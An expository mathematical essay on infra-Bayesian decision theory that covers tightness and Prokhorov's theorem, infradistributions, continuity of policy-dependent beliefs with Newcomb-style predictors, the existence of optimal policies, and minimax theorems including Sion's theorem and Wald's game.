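Whether a set of distributions is tight also depends on how an agent allows for error in its model. Suppose the agent considers every distribution on the real line within distance ε of its best estimate. If the distance is total variation, the set includes distributions with mass ε arbitrarily far from 0, so it isn't tight. If it is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest total of mass times distance moved, the set is tight. Any mass that ends up more than 2R from 0 either started more than R from 0 or moved at least R. The mass that moved that far is at most ε/R, and both amounts go to 0 as R grows. The set is also closed, so the weak compactness that *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* assumes holds for Wasserstein-1 distance on the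 real line but not for total variation.

### Prokhorov's theorem

Yuri Prokhorov's theorem relates tightness to convergence. A family of probability measures is relatively compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges weak-* to some probability measure, which may lie outside the family. The theorem has two directions:

- On any metric space, a tight family is relatively compact.
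- On a Polish space, a relatively compact family is tight.

For the first direction, we need the fact that the set of probability measures on a compact metric space is compact. *Compactify no more?* points out that this is much less obvious than the fact that every family on a compact space is tight. For example, if each measure in a sequence consists of 100 point masses, we can choose a subsequence along which all the positions and masses converge. In general, we choose a subsequence along which expectations converge for every function in a countable dense subset of the continuous functions. Expectations then converge for all continuous functions, and by the Riesz–Markov theorem the limits are the expectations under a probability measure.

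Given a tight sequence μ₁, μ₂, …, we choose compact sets K₁ ⊆ K₂ ⊆ … such that Kⱼ has probability at least 1 − 1/j under every μₙ. The compact case and a diagonal argument give a subsequence whose restrictions to each Kⱼ converge to a measure νⱼ. The limit preserves total mass because Kⱼ is compact, so νⱼ has mass at least 1 − 1/j. The νⱼ increase with j to a probability measure μ. For a bounded continuous function f, replacing μₙ with its restriction to Kⱼ, or μ with νⱼ, changes the integral by at most sup|f|/j. The integral of f under μₙ therefore converges along the subsequence to its integral under μ.

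The proof that relatively compact families are tight in Delatte's *Lecture 16. Prokhorov's theorem* (2022) begins with a countable open cover U₁, U₂, … of the space. It first shows that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that U₁ ∪ … ∪ Uₖ has probability more than 1 − ε under every measure in the family. Otherwise, for each k, some measure μₖ in the family would give this union probability at most 1 − ε. By relative compactness, a subsequence of these measures would converge to some μ. By the portmanteau theorem for open sets, each of the unions would then have probability at most 1 − ε under μ. This is a contradiction, because the unions increase to the whole space, which has probability 1.

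We apply this to balls of radius 1/m, for each m. Countably many of them cover the space because it has a countable dense subset, so we can choose finitely many whose union has probability more than 1 − ε/2ᵐ under every measure. The points that lie in the closure of this union for every m form a closed set with probability at least 1 − ε under every measure. For each m, finitely many closed balls of radius 1/m cover this set. Since the set is closed and the space is complete, it is compact. The same argument shows that any single probability measure on a Polish space is tight.

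Hirata's *Theory Prokhorov_Theorem*, which a proof assistant has checked, likewise assumes separability and completeness for this direction. The result can fail without them. The Fields Institute's *On Prokhorov spaces* credits David Preiss with finding a relatively compact family of measures on the rational numbers that isn't tight.

With finite alphabets, the space of histories is compact, so we can use the whole space as the compact set for every ε. Every family of probability measures on it is then tight, and Prokhorov's theorem adds nothing to the earlier diagonal argument.

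### Compact sets of hypotheses and priors

By Prokhorov's theorem, a closed set of probability measures on a Polish space is compact exactly when it is tight. A closed and tight credal set therefore contains a worst-case belief for every bounded continuous utility. A closed credal set that isn't tight may not contain one. For example, if the first observation n can be any whole number and the utility is 1/(n + 1), the worst-case value over the credal set of all beliefs is 0, but no belief attains it.

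Suppose the agent believes that its readings are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 and some unknown mean. The set of hypotheses is compact if the mean must lie in [−1, 1], but not if it can be any real number. Assuming that a hypothesis class is compact therefore means limiting how extreme the truth can be before any data arrive.

Let 𝓗 be a compact set of hypotheses, each a probability measure on histories. As a subset of a Polish space, 𝓗 is a compact metric space, and a prior is a probability measure on 𝓗. The compact case of Prokhorov's theorem, applied to 𝓗, shows that the set of all priors is compact. The mixture that a prior produces depends continuously on the prior, so the set of all mixtures is also compact. If the hypotheses are instead indexed by a mean that can be any real number, each prior over the mean is still tight, but the set of all such priors is not.

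The same argument applies when the hypotheses are credal sets. If they all lie inside one compact set of measures, the space of all credal sets inside it is compact under the Hausdorff distance, and the space of priors over them is compact too. Appel and Kosoy's decision-estimation coefficient measures how hard it is to learn to act well. They assume a compact class of hypotheses when they derive one version of it from another.

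### Infradistributions on Polish spaces

The duality between infradistributions and sets of a-measures failed for the limit inferior of f(n), where the first observation n can be any whole number. To extend the theory to Polish spaces, Appel and Kosoy exclude such functionals with a condition similar to tightness. A closed set C is an ε-almost-support of a functional h if, for all bounded continuous functions f and g that agree on C,

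|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε sup|f − g|.

A functional has compact almost-support if it has a compact ε-almost-support for every ε > 0. The limit inferior has no compact ε-almost-support for ε < 1. Any compact set of whole numbers is finite, and the zero function agrees on this set with the function that is 0 there and 1 elsewhere, but their limits inferior are 0 and 1.

For credal sets, compact almost-support is equivalent to tightness. If every measure in the set gives the complement of C probability at most ε, and f and g agree on C, then their expectations under each measure differ by at most ε sup|f − g|, and so do their worst-case expectations. Conversely, if some measure gives the complement of C probability above ε, then there is a continuous function that is 0 on C, lies between −1 and 0 elsewhere, and has expectation below −ε under that measure. Its worst-case expectation is also below −ε,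 although it agrees with the zero function on C, so the bound fails. For infradistributions in general, Appel and Kosoy show that compact almost-support and a finite Lipschitz constant together are equivalent to the measures m in all pairs (m, b) lying in one compact set.

The condition limits how ignorant an agent can be. Complete ignorance about a real-valued reading, where h(f) is the greatest lower bound of f, has no compact almost-support, so it isn't an infradistribution on the real line. We can restore it by adding the points −∞ and +∞, which makes the line compact. But then a continuous utility must converge to a limit as the reading tends to −∞ and as it tends to +∞, which excludes utilities such as the sine of the reading.

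### Combining steps into an infinite horizon

An infinite-horizon infradistribution starts from one-step ones. An infrakernel K assigns an infradistribution K(x) over the next observation to each past x. To combine it with an infradistribution h over x, we work backwards. For each x, we find the worst-case expectation of f(x, y) over the next observation y, and then apply h to the result:

(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ f(x, y))).

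Appel and Kosoy call this the semidirect product. In the running example, let f be 1 if the first two observations match and 0 otherwise. Whatever the first observation is, the worst-case chance of a match is 0.4. The function we pass to h is therefore the constant 0.4, and the value is 0.4, as before.

This works only if the function that we pass to h is continuous, and that can fail without compact almost-support. Let x and y be real numbers, let the agent be completely ignorant about y whatever x is, and let

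f(x, y) = max(0, 1 − |xy|).

If x = 0, the utility is 1 for every y. For any other x, the adversary can reduce the utility to 0 by choosing y = 1/x. The worst-case utility therefore jumps at x = 0, although f is continuous. If y must lie between −R and R, the worst-case utility is max(0, 1 − R|x|), which is continuous.

The definition of an infrakernel therefore requires that, for every compact set of pasts and every ε > 0, a single compact set is an ε-almost-support of K(x) for every x among those pasts. The proof in *lbit proofs 3 propositions 19 22* applies this to a sequence of pasts xₙ converging to x. These pasts and x together form a compact set, so they share a compact almost-support for the next observation. The function f is uniformly continuous on the product of these two compact sets, so f(xₙ, y) converges to f(x, y) uniformly for y in the almost-support. Values of y outside the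 almost-support change the result by only a small multiple of ε.

We can combine any finite number of steps by repeating the semidirect product. For a bounded continuous function f on infinite histories, we choose a nonempty compact set Cᵢ of observations for each step i. Let fₙ be the lowest value of f given the first n observations, when each later observation must lie in its set Cᵢ. Since fₙ depends only on the first n observations, it has a worst-case expectation Vₙ under the first n kernels. The infinite-horizon value of f is the limit of Vₙ.

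We have to prove that this limit exists and does not depend on the sets Cᵢ. In their first version, Appel and Kosoy assumed that K(x)(c) = c for every constant c. *Proofs Theorem 1* (2021) needs only that K(x)(c) ≥ c, that each K(x) has Lipschitz constant 1, that nearby pasts share compact almost-supports in the sense above, and that K(x)(f) is lower semicontinuous in x. (If utilities lie between 0 and 1, it also needs K(x)(1) = 1.) The main steps are:

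1. By induction, every finite combination of kernels meets the same conditions.
2. For a utility that depends on only the first n observations, adding later steps never lowers the value, because constants never decrease.
3. We choose the Cᵢ one after another, so that each is an almost-support for all pasts in the earlier sets. With small enough errors at each step, Vₙ can never fall much below a value it has already reached, so it can't oscillate forever.
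4. For any two choices of the sets, f is uniformly continuous on a compact set of histories that contains both. Late observations in that set barely affect f, so the two choices give the same limit.

If constants can increase at every step, the limit may be infinite, but if K(x)(c) = c it is finite.

For discounted utility with rewards between 0 and 1, convergence has a much shorter proof when K(x)(c) = c. For m > n, fₘ and fₙ differ by at most γⁿ everywhere. Adding steps n + 1 to m doesn't change the value of fₙ, and the combined functional has Lipschitz constant 1, so Vₘ and Vₙ differ by at most γⁿ. The values therefore converge, whatever sets Cᵢ we chose. We need compact almost-support to combine each pair of steps but not to take the limit.

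Compact almost-support matters for the limit when a utility is continuous but no single horizon works for all histories. This happens in the earlier question of whether the observation at step k + 1 is 0, where the whole number k is the first observation. Compactness gives a finite set of values of k that accounts for all but ε of the agent's belief, and the largest value in that set determines a horizon.

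This construction needs a topology because its functionals are defined only on continuous utilities, whereas the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem builds a single measure from kernels without one. Appel and Kosoy considered using all bounded measurable functions instead, but the dual sets would then have to include measures that are only finitely additive, and they did not pursue it. For an agent, the one-step kernels also depend on the policy. *proofs theorem 4* applies the construction separately to each policy, then proves that the resulting worst-case expectation is lower semicontinuous in the policy, a step it describes as extremely difficult.

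## Sets of beliefs that depend on the policy, and the existence of a best policy

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns a set of measures on infinite histories to each policy. A policy's worst-case value is the lowest expected utility over its set, and a best policy has the highest worst-case value. There are uncountably many policies, so we can't assume that a best one exists. In the waiting game, for instance, every policy is worse than some other. The usual existence proof compares the sets of neighbouring policies, so it requires a distance between sets.

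### The Hausdorff distance

The Hausdorff distance between two credal sets is the smallest ε such that every measure in either set is within ε of some measure in the other. For a single coin flip, the distance between biases p and q is |p − q|. If one set contains the biases from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other those from 0.3 to 0.55, the Hausdorff distance is 0.1, because the bias 0.3 is 0.1 away from the first set and no bias in the first set is more than 0.05 away from the second. The definition has to check both directions because, for example, the set containing only the bias 0.5 lies inside the first set, but the first set's endpoints are 0.1 away from it.

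We measure the distance between measures on infinite histories with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance D. The Hausdorff distance between two credal sets equals the largest difference between their worst-case expectations for any function with Lipschitz constant 1. We have already seen that this difference can't exceed the Hausdorff distance, and the reverse inequality follows by exchanging a maximum and a minimum. Two hypotheses are therefore close when they guarantee nearly the same value for every such function. Appel and Kosoy prove that the corresponding distances for general infradistributions agree up to constant factors.

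### Causal laws

An infrakernel assigns an infradistribution to each point of a space. In Gelb's example, the points are three people, and each person's infradistribution is a set of distributions over how many cats they have, from 0 to 2. We know William has two, so his set contains a single distribution. We know Carl doesn't have two, so his set contains every distribution over 0 and 1. We know nothing about Amalie, so her set contains every distribution over 0, 1 and 2. Gelb's definition also requires the map to be continuous, which is automatic for three separate people. A map defined on policies can fail to be continuous, because a sequence of policies can converge to another policy.

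Given a set of environments, a causal law maps each policy π to the smallest credal set that contains the measures produced when each environment interacts with π. In the running example, the credal set for π contains the measures under which the actions follow π and each observation is 1 with a conditional probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The sets for "always choose 0" and "always choose 1" have no measure in common, because a history records the actions as well as the observations.

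A belief function is any map from policies to sets of measures on histories, whether or not a set of environments produces it.

### Why a best policy exists

Let Θ be a belief function whose values are credal sets. The existence proof has three premises:

1. The space of policies is compact.
2. Utility is a continuous function of the infinite history.
3. If policies πₙ converge to π, the Hausdorff distance between Θ(πₙ) and Θ(π) tends to 0.

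Let V(π) be the worst-case expected utility over Θ(π), and suppose first that the utility function has Lipschitz constant L. Let Θ(π) and Θ(π′) be at Hausdorff distance ε. Some measure m in Θ(π) attains the worst case, because credal sets are weak-* compact. Some measure in Θ(π′) is within ε of m, so its expected utility is at most V(π) + Lε. Therefore V(π′) ≤ V(π) + Lε. The same argument with the policies exchanged gives

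|V(π) − V(π′)| ≤ Lε.

So V is continuous when the utility is Lipschitz. For any other continuous utility and any δ > 0, some function that depends on only finitely many steps is within δ of the utility everywhere. That function is Lipschitz, and replacing the utility with it changes V by at most δ at every policy. V is therefore a uniform limit of continuous functions, so it is continuous. Since the space of policies is compact, V attains its maximum. A best policy therefore exists, and the best policies form a closed set.

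An agent may also have a prior over countably many causal laws and rank policies by the prior-weighted average of their worst-case values. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, keeping only the first k laws changes this average by at most the total prior weight of the rest. The average is again a uniform limit of continuous functions, so some policy maximises it.

Continuity also ensures that if we change a policy infinitely many times without ever increasing its expected loss, the limiting policy has no greater expected loss either. *Proof Section to Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* uses this for problems with states. It starts with an optimal policy. For n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it replaces the policy's behaviour from step n onwards with a policy that is optimal for the state at that step. No replacement increases the expected loss. The policies converge to one whose action depends only on the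 current state, and with a continuous loss this limit is also optimal.

### Every causal law is continuous

We can prove the third premise for causal laws. Suppose two policies choose the same action after every history of fewer than T steps, and let μ be any environment. The probability of a history of length T is a product of one-step probabilities, which are the same for both policies. The two resulting measures therefore give every cylinder set of length T the same probability, so by the formula for D the distance between them is at most γᵀ.

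This bound is the same for every environment. If a measure in the first credal set is a mixture of measures from several environments, mixing the second policy's measures for those environments with the same weights gives a measure within γᵀ of it. Taking limits preserves the bound, so the Hausdorff distance between the two credal sets is at most γᵀ.

The distance between two policies is γᵗ, where t is the length of the shortest history after which they choose different actions. So a causal law never increases distances. This holds for any nonempty set of environments, even if the set is infinite or not closed. We already knew that a best policy exists for a fixed set of environments. The new proof adds the bound γᵀ, and its first part also applies to continuous belief functions that don't come from any set of environments.

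### Why total variation doesn't work

Gelb's 2025 post on credal sets introduces the Hausdorff distance with total variation as the distance between measures. It then states that every causal law is continuous, but the proof uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance. Under total variation, no causal law is continuous if the agent has at least two actions.

Let π be the policy "always choose 0", and let π_T choose 0 until step T and 1 from then on. As T grows, π_T converges to π. But for every T, the event "the action at step T is 1" has probability 1 under every measure the law assigns to π_T and probability 0 under every measure it assigns to π, so the two sets of measures are at Hausdorff distance 1.

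The argument works even with a single environment, so it does not depend on ambiguity. Recording only the observations would not solve the problem in general. In the earlier environment, the chance of a 1 is 0.6 if the agent repeats its previous action and 0.4 if it switches. The policy π_T switches only once, at step T, so its observations are at total variation distance 0.2 from those of π, however large T is.

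We can repair the definition by using the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance throughout. This also changes which sets are closed. For example, the measures under which a 1 almost surely appears form a convex set that is closed in total variation but not in the new distance. If the reward equals the observation, their expected discounted utilities come arbitrarily close to 0, because the first 1 can be arbitrarily late, but none equals 0. The existence proof would therefore already fail for this set at the step that picks a worst-case measure.

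### Predictors

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in an opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. The agent may also take a second box, which always contains a smaller amount. If the game repeats and the predictor looks several rounds ahead, the contents of the opaque box depend on what the agent's policy would do later. An environment takes only the history and the latest action as input, so it can't represent this dependence, but a belief function can because it takes the whole policy. The proof of continuity for causal laws no longer applies, however, so Appel and Kosoy made continuity one of their conditions on hypotheses.

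Two predictors illustrate the condition. One fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds. The condition permits this predictor. If two policies first differ at round t, for t ≥ 100, they lead to the same history for at least the first t − 100 rounds, so the distance between the resulting measures is at most γᵗ⁻¹⁰⁰. This bound is γᵗ times the constant γ⁻¹⁰⁰, which is about 37,600 for γ = 0.9. The belief function is still continuous, but the constant is so large that the bound is useful only when the policies first differ very late.

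A predictor may even examine the whole policy, provided that the influence of distant rounds fades. For example, it could give round t the weight (1 − β)βᵗ, where 0 < β < 1, and fill the first box with probability equal to the total weight of the rounds in which the agent would one-box. Changing the policy from round t onwards then changes this probability by at most βᵗ.

The condition rules out a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will one-box forever. As n grows, the policy "one-box for n rounds, then take both boxes forever" converges to "always one-box". But for every n, the first box is empty under the former policy and full under the latter, so the measures stay at distance 1.

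A set of permitted predictors can have the same problem. For each N, let one predictor look N rounds ahead, and let the agent have Knightian uncertainty about N. If the agent one-boxes for n rounds and then takes both boxes, every predictor with N > n leaves the first box empty. If the agent always one-boxes, they all fill it. Each predictor is continuous in the policy on its own, but the set is not. Appel and Kosoy therefore require, for each ε, a single horizon such that policy changes beyond it alter the present behaviour of every predictor in the set by at most ε. A prior over N also solves the problem. If lookahead N has probability 2⁻ᴺ, very long lookaheads have little weight and the mixture is continuous.

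When applying the condition to sets of a-measures, Appel and Kosoy compare only the pairs (m, b) for which the mass of m plus b is below a bound high enough to include every minimal point. The bound is needed because, under the original upper completion, the set for a policy π contains pairs with arbitrarily large extra mass on any history that π can produce. If another policy can't produce that history, those pairs are arbitrarily far from its set, so the Hausdorff distance is infinite even when the policies differ only very late.

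### Is the exclusion a claim about agents?

Suppose the opaque box gives a reward of 0.9 when full, and the other box gives 0.1. Suppose also that the predictor fills the opaque box in every round if the policy one-boxes after every history, and never fills it otherwise. Always one-boxing then has discounted utility 0.9, and every other policy has at most 0.1. So this problem has a best policy even though it does not satisfy the continuity condition.

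Suppose the boxes contain fines instead of rewards, and utility is 1 minus the discounted fines. The predictor fills the opaque box in every round if the policy would one-box forever as long as it found only empty boxes, and in no round otherwise. To keep the opaque box empty, the agent has to take both boxes at some round, but the resulting fine of 0.1 lowers utility less the longer the agent waits. Taking both boxes only at round n gives utility 1 − 0.1(1 − γ)γⁿ, while one-boxing forever gives 0.1. Waiting another round always gives higher utility, so there is no best policy. If the belief function is continuous, a best policy exists for every continuous utility. Without continuity, whether one exists depends on the problem.

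V need only be upper semicontinuous, rather than continuous, for a maximum to exist. A later version of infra-Bayesianism requires only that V be lower semicontinuous for each continuous utility, which guarantees a worst policy but not a best one.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* provides a setting where the difference matters. It replaces environments with semi-environments, whose probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1. The agent minimises its worst-case expected loss, and missing probability contributes no loss. Suppose that every infinite history has loss 1, and that if the agent first chooses action 1 at step n, only 1/(n + 1) of the probability remains. The expected loss is then 1/(n + 1), or 1 if the agent never chooses action 1. A policy can therefore bring the expected loss as close to 0 as we like, but no policy attains 0.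 If V is 1 minus the expected loss, V approaches 1 as n grows but is 0 for the limiting policy, which never chooses action 1. Lower semicontinuity allows this downward jump.

An agent can often do without a best policy. If utilities are bounded, then for every ε > 0 some policy comes within ε of the least upper bound, and proving this requires no topology. If continuity were required only to guarantee that a best policy exists, it would be mostly a convenience.

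Appel and Kosoy also defend the restriction as natural, interpreting it as the assumption that the very distant future only weakly influences the present through predictions. An agent can then find out how a predictor responds by committing itself for a bounded time. This is plausible for a predictor that simulates the agent, because a simulation covers only finitely many rounds in a finite time. But a predictor that reads the agent's program might be able to prove that the agent one-boxes forever, and such a proof can be short. The limits of physical predictors therefore don't justify the restriction in every case, so it is a substantive assumption about the agent's surroundings.

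### How finite horizons determine the infinite one

Continuity has another role in the theory, which concerns partial policies. A predictor can violate the truncation rule that ordinary environments obey, because two policies with the same beginning can lead to different first observations. With sets, the shorter policy can keep both possibilities, along with their mixtures. Appel and Kosoy's consistency condition has two parts:

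- **From finite to infinite:** a measure belongs to the set for an infinite policy exactly when each of its truncations belongs to the set for the corresponding finite part of the policy.
- **From infinite to finite:** the set for a finite part is the closed convex hull of the truncations of all measures in the sets for its infinite extensions.

They prove that under their other conditions, including continuity, the sets of beliefs for finite policies determine those for infinite policies, and vice versa. Compactness ensures that the sets for infinite policies aren't empty. It lets us choose a measure for each finite part of an infinite policy so that each measure truncates to the one before. By the extension theorem, these measures define a single measure on infinite histories.

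The predictor that requires one-boxing forever shows why continuity is needed. Consider the finite policy "one-box for n rounds, then stop". An agent that follows it finds n full boxes if it then one-boxes forever, but n empty ones if it later takes both boxes. By the second part of the condition, the set for this finite policy contains both outcomes. This is true for every n, so by the first part, the set for "always one-box" must also contain the history in which every box is empty. With the original rewards, the worst-case utility of always one-boxing falls from 0.9 to 0, while taking both boxes every time still gives 0.1. Reconstructing the hypothesis from its finite parts therefore changes the agent's choice from one-boxing to taking both boxes.

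The reconstruction works for the predictor that looks 100 rounds ahead. If the agent one-boxes for n rounds, every extension leads to full boxes in at least the first n − 100 rounds. As n grows, this eventually covers every round, so only the history in which every box is full remains.

The first part of the condition also excludes the hypothesis that the long-run frequency of 1s is 0.5, since every finite sequence of observations is compatible with it. Appel and Kosoy add the missing measures because no finite observation could rule them out. This is a good reason for hypotheses about the observations themselves, but a weaker one for hypotheses about predictors. An agent that has decided to one-box forever can know its policy without observing its future actions, and the predictor's response depends on that policy from the first round.

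## Minimax theorems for worst-case decisions

If a policy's worst-case value varies continuously with the policy, some policy attains the highest worst-case value. A minimax theorem establishes that the agent can secure the same value whether it chooses before or after the environment. The two results are easy to confuse because both concern a maximum of minima, but the minimax theorem depends on convexity as well as topology.

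### Choosing before or after the environment

Let f(μ, ν) be the expected utility when the agent chooses μ and the environment chooses ν. If the agent chooses first, the most it can guarantee is the maximin value, sup_μ inf_ν f(μ, ν). If it chooses after learning ν, it can secure the minimax value, inf_ν sup_μ f(μ, ν). The maximin value never exceeds the minimax value, because an agent that knows ν can always ignore it. When the two are equal, game theorists call the common number the value of the game.

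In matching pennies, the agent and the environment each pick 0 or 1, and the agent receives 1 if the picks match and 0 otherwise. The two numbers depend on who may randomise:

| Who may randomise | Maximin value | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| Only the environment | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only the agent | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The agent has a maximin choice in all four cases, but we can exchange the order of choice only in the last case. An agent with a credal set and deterministic policies is in the second row, because credal sets are convex and sets of deterministic policies aren't.

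### Von Neumann's and Sion's theorems

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928. As Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, states it, μ and ν range over finite-dimensional simplices M and N, f is bilinear, and the conclusion is that

max_μ min_ν f(μ, ν) = min_ν max_μ f(μ, ν).

A simplex here is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of options, and f is bilinear if it is linear in each argument with the other fixed. The theorem therefore covers every game in which both sides have finitely many options and may randomise.

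Sion's own theorem allows infinitely many options and replaces linearity with weaker conditions:

- M and N are convex subsets of linear topological spaces, and at least one of them is compact.
- For every ν and every number c, the set of μ with f(μ, ν) ≥ c is closed and convex. In other words, f is upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in μ.
- For every μ and every c, the set of ν with f(μ, ν) ≤ c is closed and convex. In other words, f is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in ν.

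The conclusion is that sup inf f = inf sup f.

Expected utility is linear in mixtures on both sides. For such functions, an earlier theorem by Kneser and Fan requires a topology on only one side, and its proof shows how each hypothesis is used. Suppose that M is compact, f is upper semicontinuous in μ, and c is any number above the maximin value.

1. For every μ, some ν gives f(μ, ν) < c. By semicontinuity, each ν does this for an open set of μ.
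2. These open sets cover M. By compactness, finitely many choices ν₁, …, νₖ are enough to cover it.
3. The vectors (f(μ, ν₁), …, f(μ, νₖ)) form a convex set, because M is convex and f is linear in μ. None of them has all its entries at or above c. A hyperplane therefore separates this set from the vectors that do, which gives non-negative weights w₁, …, wₖ with sum 1 such that Σ wᵢ f(μ, νᵢ) ≤ c for every μ.
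4. Since N is convex, it contains the mixture of ν₁, …, νₖ with these weights. This mixture holds the agent to at most c, so the minimax value is at most c.

Sion remarks that for functions of this kind, compactness and semicontinuity serve only to reduce the problem to finitely many dimensions. If f is only quasi-concave and quasi-convex, step 3 fails and semicontinuity is needed for more than this reduction. In Sion's example, μ and ν are numbers between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if μ < 1/2 and ν = 0, or if μ ≥ 1/2 and ν = 1, and otherwise it is 1. The environment can make the payoff 0 for any μ, and the agent can make it 1 for any ν. The only hypothesis that fails is upper semicontinuity in μ when ν = 1, where the payoff drops from 1 to 0 at μ = 1/2.

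For infinite histories over finite alphabets, let μ be a probability measure on deterministic policies and ν a mixture of environments from some set. The policies form a compact space, so the measures on them do too. If utility is bounded and upper semicontinuous, expected utility is upper semicontinuous in μ. The Kneser–Fan theorem then lets us exchange the maximum over μ and the infimum over ν for any set of environments, closed or not. The result applies, for example, to an agent that cares only that disaster never happens.

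Under the same assumptions, the agent has a best μ, but the environment may have no worst ν, as we saw for disasters. Both exist if utility is continuous and the set of environments is closed.

### Naming the larger number

In one game, the agent names a whole number m while the environment names a whole number n, and the agent receives 1 if m ≥ n and 0 otherwise. *Zero-sum games with charges* (Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva, 2017) describes this as a version of a game Abraham Wald used in 1945 to show that infinite games need not have a value.

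Randomising doesn't help, because any probability distribution on the whole numbers is tight. For every ε > 0 there is therefore a number that the agent's choice reaches with probability less than ε, and the environment can hold the agent's expected payoff below ε by naming that number. The maximin value is therefore 0, and the same argument with the roles exchanged gives a minimax value of 1. The payoff is bilinear in the two distributions and the sets of distributions are convex, so the minimax theorem fails for lack of compactness.

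We can try to make the strategy sets compact by reading m and n as the steps at which the agent and its opponent stop waiting, and adding the option "never". The agent wins if m ≥ n. Suppose that a player who never stops loses to one who does. Against any fixed finite n, the agent's payoff is then 1 for every finite m ≥ n but 0 for "never", so it isn't upper semicontinuous in m. Whatever mixture one player chooses, the other can still win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by stopping late enough, so the maximin and minimax values are still 0 and 1.

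Suppose instead that "never" beats every finite time. Then never stopping is best for both players. The game now has a value, but it is whatever payoff v we arbitrarily assign to the case where neither stops, which no one could ever observe. No v makes the payoff continuous, because the payoff is 0 when the environment never stops and the agent stops at any finite time m, and 1 when the agent never stops and the environment stops at any finite time n.

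Capping the numbers leads to the same ambiguity. Both players name the cap, so the value is the payoff for a tie, which is 1 under the rules above and would be 0 if the environment won ties. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* uses a game on the unit square that has no value to warn about finite approximations of infinite games in general. According to *All Games*, Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game with compact action sets and jointly continuous payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, while the discontinuities in the Sion–Wolfe game rule out even approximate equilibria.

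Some game theorists give up countable additivity instead. A finitely additive probability can assign 0 to each individual number, so a player who uses one behaves much like a player who never stops. Capraro (2011), in *Solution of Wald's Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies*, reports that the game then has a value, but that the value depends on the order of integration. The agent wins with probability 1 against every n if we average over m first, but loses with probability 1 for every m if we average over n first. Capraro makes the game fair by restricting the players to certain pairs of strategies.

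*Finitely additive stochastic games with Borel measurable payoffs* (Maitra and Sudderth, 1998) proves that a wide class of games with finitely additive probabilities has a value. However, a worst-case agent gains nothing from finitely additive strategies in the number game. Flesch and colleagues consider a pessimistic player, who evaluates each pair of strategies by the lowest expected payoff compatible with it. They prove that when the action sets are countable, this player can guarantee exactly as much with finitely additive strategies as with countably additive ones.

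Discounting solves the problem more simply. The agent receives 1/2 + γᵏ/2 for a win, 1/2 − γᵏ/2 for a loss, and 1/2 if either player never stops, where k is the later of the two stopping times. This payoff is continuous. Either player can secure 1/2 by never stopping, so the value is 1/2.

### Randomising once or at every step

An agent can randomise by drawing a deterministic policy at the start and following it, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, or by drawing a new action after each finite history, which they call a behaviour strategy. Reinforcement learning researchers call a behaviour strategy a stochastic policy. Expected utility is linear in the weights of a mixed strategy, but not in the one-step probabilities of a stochastic policy.

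Suppose an agent acts twice, cannot remember its first action, and receives 1 if the two actions match. If it chooses action 1 with probability p the first time and q the second, its expected payoff is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The payoff is 1 at (0, 0) and at (1, 1) but only 1/2 midway between them, so it isn't quasi-concave. We therefore can't apply Sion's theorem to the square of pairs (p, q), even though the square is compact and convex and the payoff is continuous.

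The exchange can fail. Suppose the environment picks a bit, and the agent receives 1 only if both of its actions equal that bit. If the agent randomises its actions independently, playing 1 with probabilities p and q, its guarantee is the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). Their product is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4, which the agent attains with p = q = 1/2. But if the agent knows how the environment randomises, it can play the more likely bit twice and win with probability at least 1/2, with equality when the bit is fair. The maximin value is therefore 1/4 and the minimax value 1/2. A mixed strategy that tosses one fair coin at the start and uses the result for both actions raises the maximin value to 1/2.

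An agent that remembers its first action can achieve the same by tossing a coin at the first step and repeating the result at the second. Kuhn's theorem generalises this. As Foo and Schipper (2025) state it, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Perfect recall means players remember everything they have observed and done. A policy that takes the whole finite history as input satisfies this condition.

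With finite alphabets, we can construct the equivalent stochastic policy directly. Let w(h) be the probability that the policy drawn at the start takes the actions in h when it receives the observations in h. After h, the stochastic policy chooses action a with probability w(ha)/w(h), where w(ha) is the probability that the drawn policy also takes a next. If w(h) is 0, the stochastic policy can choose any action. The product of these ratios along a history h is w(h), so both ways of randomising produce the same measure on infinite histories in every environment.

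The formula weights each deterministic policy by its probability given the actions taken so far. In an equal mixture of "always 0" and "always 1", only "always 1" is consistent with a first action of 1, so the stochastic policy then repeats action 1 with certainty. Averaging the two policies' instructions after each history would make the second action 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the first.

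Conversely, any stochastic policy is equivalent to a mixed one. The agent can independently draw an action for every finite history in advance, and because the interaction passes through each history at most once, the agent never reuses a draw.

With real-valued observations, this would require uncountably many draws. Robert Aumann's 1964 chapter *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games* extended Kuhn's theorem to infinite games. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, follow Aumann in describing a randomised strategy as a function of the available information and random numbers between 0 and 1. In a mixed strategy, each decision may depend on all of the player's random numbers, while in a behaviour strategy each decision has its own. They prove that the two kinds are equivalent under perfect recall, even with continuous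 action sets, and that the equivalence requires perfect recall.

We can therefore prove a minimax theorem for mixed strategies and then carry out the best mixed strategy one step at a time. Mixing environments, like mixing strategies, is different from averaging their probabilities at each step. For example, if we choose between coins of bias 0.4 and 0.6 with equal probability and flip the chosen coin twice, the flips match with probability 0.52. If we instead average the biases at each step, we get a fair coin, and the flips match with probability 0.5.

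### Least favourable priors

Suppose the exchange holds, μ* attains the maximin value, and ν* attains the minimax value. Then for every μ and ν,

f(μ, ν*) ≤ f(μ*, ν*) ≤ f(μ*, ν).

Statisticians call ν* a least favourable prior. The first inequality means that μ* is Bayes-optimal for an agent with the prior ν*, so the maximin agent makes a choice that some Bayesian could make.

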